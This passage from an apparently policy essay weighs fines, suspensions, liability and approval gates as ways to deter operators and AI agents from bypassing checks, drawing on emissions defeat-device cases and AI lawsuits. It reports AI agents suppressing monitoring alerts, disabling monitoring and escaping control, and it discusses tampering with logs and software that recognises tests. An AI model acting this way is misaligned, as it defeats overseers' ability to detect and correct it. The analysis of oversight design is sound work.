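The operator is the most dangerous of the four because it has both a motive and access. Effective countermeasures put something out of its reach, such as a checkpoint on the auditor's computer or a limit only a regulator can raise. Denying the agent write access to the gate, the supplier list and the log is usually enough to prevent it from tampering. This precaution is worth taking whatever one thinks of the agent's motives. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered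 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The last row of the table describes the hardest case to police, because an operator can change what the gate covers without falsifying anything. If the firm decides that repairs are "routine maintenance" and need no gate, the log still verifies and the heartbeats still arrive. Something similar happened with alcohol interlocks in Washington State, where prosecutors reduced charges to offences that didn't require the device. The auditor could ask for the total value of ungated payments each month. If it rises from 5,000 to 90,000 euros after the firm changes what the gate covers, she can examine the payments that no longer need a gate.

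An overseer may fail to report violations because the operator pays its fee, because it has too few staff, or because nobody checks its work. Better cryptography doesn't help with any of these problems. Someone else has to test the overseer, for instance by planting ten known violations a year in the logs and counting how many it reports. It also helps if the operator's bank or insurer chooses the auditor.

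### When compliance pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed offending as a choice between a gain and a risk. If G is the gain from a violation, p the probability of detection and F the penalty, a firm that cares only about its average profit does better to comply when

p × F ≥ G

Suppose that switching off the gate would earn the firm 200,000 euros. If an overseer would detect this 25% of the time, the penalty has to reach 800,000 euros to offset the expected gain. When 1% of actions are missing from the log, an auditor who makes 300 random checks has a 95% chance of detecting it. At that detection rate, a penalty of about 210,000 euros is enough.

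F includes everything the firm loses when caught. If the authority only takes back the 200,000 euros, a firm facing a 25% chance of detection still expects to keep 150,000. Taking back the gain therefore deters only if detection is certain. Otherwise, the authority has to impose a fine as well.

Repeated checks help a great deal against a violation that continues. An auditor with a 25% chance of noticing it each month has a 97% chance of noticing it at least once in a year (1 − 0.75¹²). This holds only if the checks are independent. If the auditor repeats the same test, a weakness that lets the firm pass in January will probably let it pass in February too.

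Under Becker's condition, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the probability of detection, but Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its size. Raising a fine above a firm's assets also adds no deterrence, because the firm can't lose more than it has. If the company running the agent has assets of 300,000 euros, a fine of 800,000 has no more effect than one of 300,000, and the probability of detection would have to reach 67% to deter the company.

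Violators often can't pay the full penalty. The Justice Department settled with XDP, which had made or sold over 27,000 devices for disabling diesel emission controls, for $1,125,000, or about $42 per device. The department had reduced the amount because the company couldn't afford more. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* gives a civil penalty of $4,527 for each sale, which would have come to about $122 million for the 27,000 devices. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring operators to hold insurance or pay a deposit before they run an agent.

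The gain can also be hard to measure precisely in money. A firm that removes a gate mostly saves time, and a developer that tests a model with less monitoring may release it a few weeks before a competitor. If the gain is between 100,000 and 400,000 euros, the necessary penalty is between 400,000 and 1.6 million euros at 25% detection, and between about 105,000 and 421,000 euros at 95%. Better detection therefore also makes errors in estimating the gain less important.

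A fine has no effect on an AI agent, so penalties have to fall on the companies behind it. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that US legal doctrine treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't escape liability by blaming its software.

Which company pays still matters, because the operator can set the limit and choose the tools, but only the developer can change the model. Dickinson Wright describes one of the biggest providers' updated contract terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If courts enforce such terms, that developer has less financial reason to fix a model that keeps looking for ways around gates. A large bank might negotiate a better contract, but the firm with the purchasing agent probably couldn't. Putting all the liability on the developer would be no better,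 since the firm could then raise its limit at the developer's expense.

A fine on a company can also fail to deter the employees whose decisions lead to it. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on fast payment gains from a higher limit, while the shareholders pay the fine.

### Emission controls that cut engine power

Most modern diesel trucks spray a urea solution, known in the US as diesel exhaust fluid, into the exhaust. A catalyst uses it to turn nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, into nitrogen and water. The engine would run just as well without the fluid, so a driver could save money by not buying it. To prevent this, manufacturers under US rules added software that warns the driver when the tank is nearly empty, then reduces the engine's power, and finally limits the truck's speed, in some cases to about 5 miles an hour.

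This gate checks whether there is fluid in the tank. If there isn't, it restricts the engine in steps, which is safer on a motorway than stopping it at once. But a faulty sensor can trigger the same restrictions when the tank is full, and a farmer may lose a day of the harvest waiting for a mechanic. Such false blocks give honest owners a reason to remove the whole system. Owners also had other reasons, such as more power, better fuel economy or cheaper repairs, so fixing the sensors wouldn't have ended the tampering.

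### Volkswagen and the test it recognised

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a defeat device, software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company installed this software in millions of cars worldwide, including about half a million in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*.

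The software passed every test from the 2009 model year onwards, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their readings were an independent record, and the software could not detect that the journey was a test. For the same reason, an auditor who sends the purchasing agent suspicious test invoices should make them otherwise look like normal ones and vary the dates.

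Volkswagen spent $14.7 billion to settle claims and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine, according to FindLaw. Together these were about $35,000 for each US car, though much of the settlement went on buying back and repairing cars. If the software had saved the company $1,000 per car (an invented figure), a 3% chance of detection would have been enough for the expected cost of cheating to exceed the savings.

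Volkswagen's managers may have thought detection even less likely than that. They may also have expected a much smaller penalty, and had reason to. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines paid 83.4 million dollars in civil penalties over similar software in 1.3 million engines, or about 64 dollars per engine, although they also had to pay to develop cleaner engines. A penalty can deter a firm only if the firm expects it, and nobody in 2009 expected a penalty of 35,000 dollars a car.

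One of the seven, Cummins, was caught again. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, found the company's defeat devices in more than 600,000 RAM pickup trucks. Cummins agreed to a civil penalty of 1.675 billion dollars, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, or at most about 2,800 dollars a truck. It also has to repair at least 85% of the trucks within three years or pay more. Adding a repair requirement to a fine is useful because it ties part of the penalty to whether the violation ends.

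### Half a million altered pickup trucks

At the same time, individual owners of diesel pickups were tampering with their own trucks. They paid workshops to remove the emission equipment and reprogram the engine, or bought the parts and did it themselves. The EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), sent to state air-quality agencies that November, estimated that more than 550,000 trucks had been altered. According to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, that was about 15% of all the diesel trucks originally certified with these controls.

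The trucks' excess pollution over their lifetimes came to more than 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, or roughly one ton per truck, and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles. The extra nitrogen oxides equal the emissions of 9 million additional pickups, or about 16 ordinary pickups for each altered truck. An average over all trucks would hide this. Similarly, an operator could report that 85% of its agents run behind a gate while the other 15% cause most of the losses.

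The EPA's estimate rests on evidence, including sales records, that investigators gathered in civil cases over about five years. It covers pickups weighing 8,500 to 14,000 pounds that owners altered after 2009 and before 2020. It could be too low, since the EPA can't have investigated every seller, or somewhat too high if some buyers never fitted the parts. Even so, it is far better than anything available on alcohol interlocks, for which there is no reliable tampering rate. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) describes it as apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure tampering with emission systems. Such tampering had been spreading for about ten years by then.

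FindLaw points out that Volkswagen gave regulators a single target, whereas many companies sold parts for pickups. The EPA went after sellers because there are fewer of them than owners. Rudy's, a parts seller in North Carolina, and its owner agreed to pay 10 million dollars under a plea agreement and civil settlement with the Justice Department. Operators also faced enforcement. The National Law Review reports that Abbyland Trucking, which had installed such software on its own trucks and those of its customers, paid 75,000 dollars and began a programme to uninstall it.

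Regulators of AI agents may face both patterns. A developer that built a hidden bypass into its product would resemble Volkswagen, with one offender and a very large number of copies. Thousands of small operators that each download a tool to remove the approval step would be more like the pickup owners, and pursuing the tool's distributors would probably achieve more than fining each operator.

### The rules and prosecutions ease

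In August 2025 the EPA asked manufacturers to change the software in existing trucks so that power falls later and less sharply when the diesel exhaust fluid runs out or a sensor fails. It also said that new trucks must avoid a sudden and severe loss of power from the 2027 model year. The agency cited farmers and truckers stranded by faults in the system. Their complaint was reasonable, and fewer false blocks should weaken one motive for tampering. But the change also gives drivers who don't refill the tank more time to pollute. A more exact remedy would have kept the old schedule for an empty tank and extended it only for sensor faults, if the software could reliably tell the two apart.

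Prosecution eased as well. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emission controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' on-board diagnostic systems. E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* quotes the department as wanting to avoid "overcriminalization". According to CBS News, career prosecutors and EPA lawyers had rejected the untested theory that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche relied on, that these violations are only civil offences.

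Civil penalties remain, at $45,268 for each altered engine according to Fleet Maintenance. This may still be a serious threat to a large manufacturer. The change matters more for small workshops and sellers like XDP, because they can't pay such sums but could previously have faced prison. The EPA's count stops before 2020, so it can't show whether tampering has increased since.

The law against defeat devices is still in force, but the consequences a seller risks by breaking it have changed a great deal within about a year. A gate for AI agents could weaken in the same way, even if the rule behind it is never repealed.

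### Fines under the AI Act

Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act set these maximum fines. Each maximum is the higher of the two figures, except that Article 99 caps fines for smaller companies at the lower one.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, including unlawful live face recognition | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | August 2025 |
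| Breach of the duties on high-risk systems, including logs and human oversight | 15 million euros or 3% | When the duties begin, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | 7.5 million euros or 1% | August 2025 |
| Breach by a provider of a general-purpose AI model (Article 101) | 15 million euros or 3% | August 2026 |

National authorities impose the first three kinds of fine, and the European Commission imposes the fourth. Each EU country decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, so a police force that unlawfully uses facial recognition might pay nothing.

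A large company that fails to keep a log risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover (second row), while one that sends the authority an incomplete log risks up to 1% for the misleading answer (third row). A company with a serious violation in its log might therefore prefer to edit the log. The authority could argue that an edited log also breaches the duty to keep one. It must also consider intent and whether the company reported the violation itself. Still, the deterrent would be clearer if the maximum fine were higher for falsifying a log than for the violation being concealed.

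The fines may also be too low for smaller firms. A recruitment agency with a turnover of 20 million euros would face at most 600,000 euros for a breach of its logging duty. If the firm gains 200,000 euros from the breach, even the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. Since the Act doesn't require a gate on individual actions, an operator that removes such a gate may owe no fine.

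### The American bill and the lawsuits

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill, which has no legal force, would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it didn't implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an offender.

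The bill addresses a gap in hacking laws, which generally require that someone broke in intentionally or knowingly. When an agent finds its own way into a server, there may be no such person. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same difficulty before the Senate. Recklessness and "reason to know" are easier to prove, and the evidence would often be a developer's own logs and test results. Some developers could therefore become reluctant to test for hacking ability, so courts would need to treat a failure to test as a failure of safeguards.

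The bill covers only hacking. It wouldn't apply if the purchasing agent paid a fraudster 4,200 euros through the firm's own account, because the agent wouldn't have broken into anything. It also wouldn't punish an operator for editing its own log. A broader proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims when a system harms them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office.

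Without waiting for Congress, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

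No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a more specific allegation, that before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If the state proves this, the case will be largely about a failure to act on a log.

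The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes. But if the figure is right, outsiders had detected only some of the incidents, and it took a state investigation to reveal how many they had missed.

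California seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities the state names, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation, because it counted individual marketing communications. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and seeks a court order requiring the company to change its practices, which could well cost it more than the penalties.

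### Comparing the sanctions

Fines are easy to adjust, and an authority can collect them without interrupting anyone's work. But to set a fine that meets Becker's condition, the authority has to estimate both the offender's gain and the chance of detection, and the offender may be unable to pay.

An authority can suspend a company's permission to run agents without making such an estimate, and the suspension has more effect the more the company depends on them. Volkswagen didn't admit to its emissions-cheating software until US regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. A suspension would be mild for the purchasing firm. A clerk taking ten minutes per payment could make March's 812 payments by hand in about 135 hours, so a month without the agent would cost roughly a month's wages. A month's suspension could ruin a company that sells agents,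 and it would also harm a hospital that relied on those agents. An authority can reduce that harm by suspending only sales to new customers or only the riskiest actions.

Several US proposals include some form of suspension. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) says the registry in his bill is meant to let the regulator "quickly curtail" products that violate consumers' trust. A House bill would go further and let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Because that power is so strong, it needs a quick appeal process.

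A longer gating period is a milder penalty. After a violation, the overseer could require a grant for every payment for six months, much as some US states extend an interlock order after failed breath tests. At two minutes per payment, this would take the purchasing firm about 27 hours a month. The threat is weak, because a firm that gains 200,000 euros from a violation will accept 160 hours of extra work over the six months. But the gating reduces the risk while it lasts, whether or not the firm responds to incentives. It suits careless operators better than dishonest ones, who could bypass the stricter gate in the same way as the old one.

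Personal liability penalizes people who would otherwise leave the company to pay. US courts sentenced one Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. In AI, the Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a suit over harm to the state's residents, and Murphy has said that his bill would threaten executives with prison. Personal liability is the best way to deal with firms that can't pay. But it can fall on a subordinate who only carried out a decision, and it gives managers a reason to keep bad news out of the records. A law could counter the second problem by punishing people more heavily for falsifying a log than for a mistake they recorded honestly.

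A moderate fine and a longer gating period seem proportionate for an operator who commits one careless violation. Deliberately tampering with a log justifies suspension and personal liability, because it also destroys the evidence that every other sanction depends on.

### Gates beforehand or liability afterwards

Hawley argues that AI companies should be liable because people who make a product should pay for the damage it does. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicted at the Senate hearing in September that these companies would give more attention to training their models if they knew they would be liable. Liability also leaves the choice of safeguard to the company, which usually knows its system better than a regulator does. An operator with an unusual but safe design wouldn't have to install a gate it doesn't need. Ohm told the senators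 that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new technology. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which an injured person wouldn't have to prove fault.

The case for requiring gates is strongest where liability is likely to fail. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between safety rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Companies' better knowledge of the risk favours liability. The second and third considerations often favour gates for AI agents, because a small operator can do far more damage than it can pay for, and someone who loses 40 euros to a mistaken charge is unlikely to sue. Blycha and colleagues add that existing legal processes may be unable to trace the evidence to the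 responsible person.

On cost, the fourth consideration, liability looks cheaper than a gate because courts act only after harm, while a gate checks every action. For payments, though, most of a gate's cost comes from false blocks and human approvals, and a rule requiring the gate only for irreversible actions or large sums would avoid much of it.

Liability also comes too late for some kinds of harm. Compensation can replace the 4,200 euros, but it can't make public medical records private again. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned within days which company was responsible, and that company is rich. Even so, California filed its suit four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years.

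Many Republicans oppose both approaches because they think further regulation would slow American development. Trump has repeatedly argued this, and at the hearing Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. Their concern has some basis, since compliance costs tend to burden small companies most, and a rule that delayed useful medical or defensive systems would also harm people. The White House instead obtained a voluntary commitment from AI companies that Trump called "morally binding". According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

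The objection is more convincing against broad limits on developing models than against gates on what deployed agents do. Requiring the purchasing agent to obtain a signature for large payments would hardly delay anyone's research. Incidents also slow development. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI pointed out in its defense against another suit that it had slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Liability without gates could discourage the use of agents even more than gates would. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability becomes an obstacle to using agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

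Liability and legislation also overlap in practice. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns past harm, but according to Dickinson Wright the state wants the court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. If the court agreed, a judge rather than a legislature would have imposed a gate, and it would bind only OpenAI. Congress could instead impose the duty on every company, and let an operator use a tested gate and a complete log as a partial defence in court. That defence should fail if the operator raised the gate's limits or exempted the action that did the harm. Otherwise a firm could buy a certified gate, set it to allow everything, and be safer from lawsuits than a firm with no gate.
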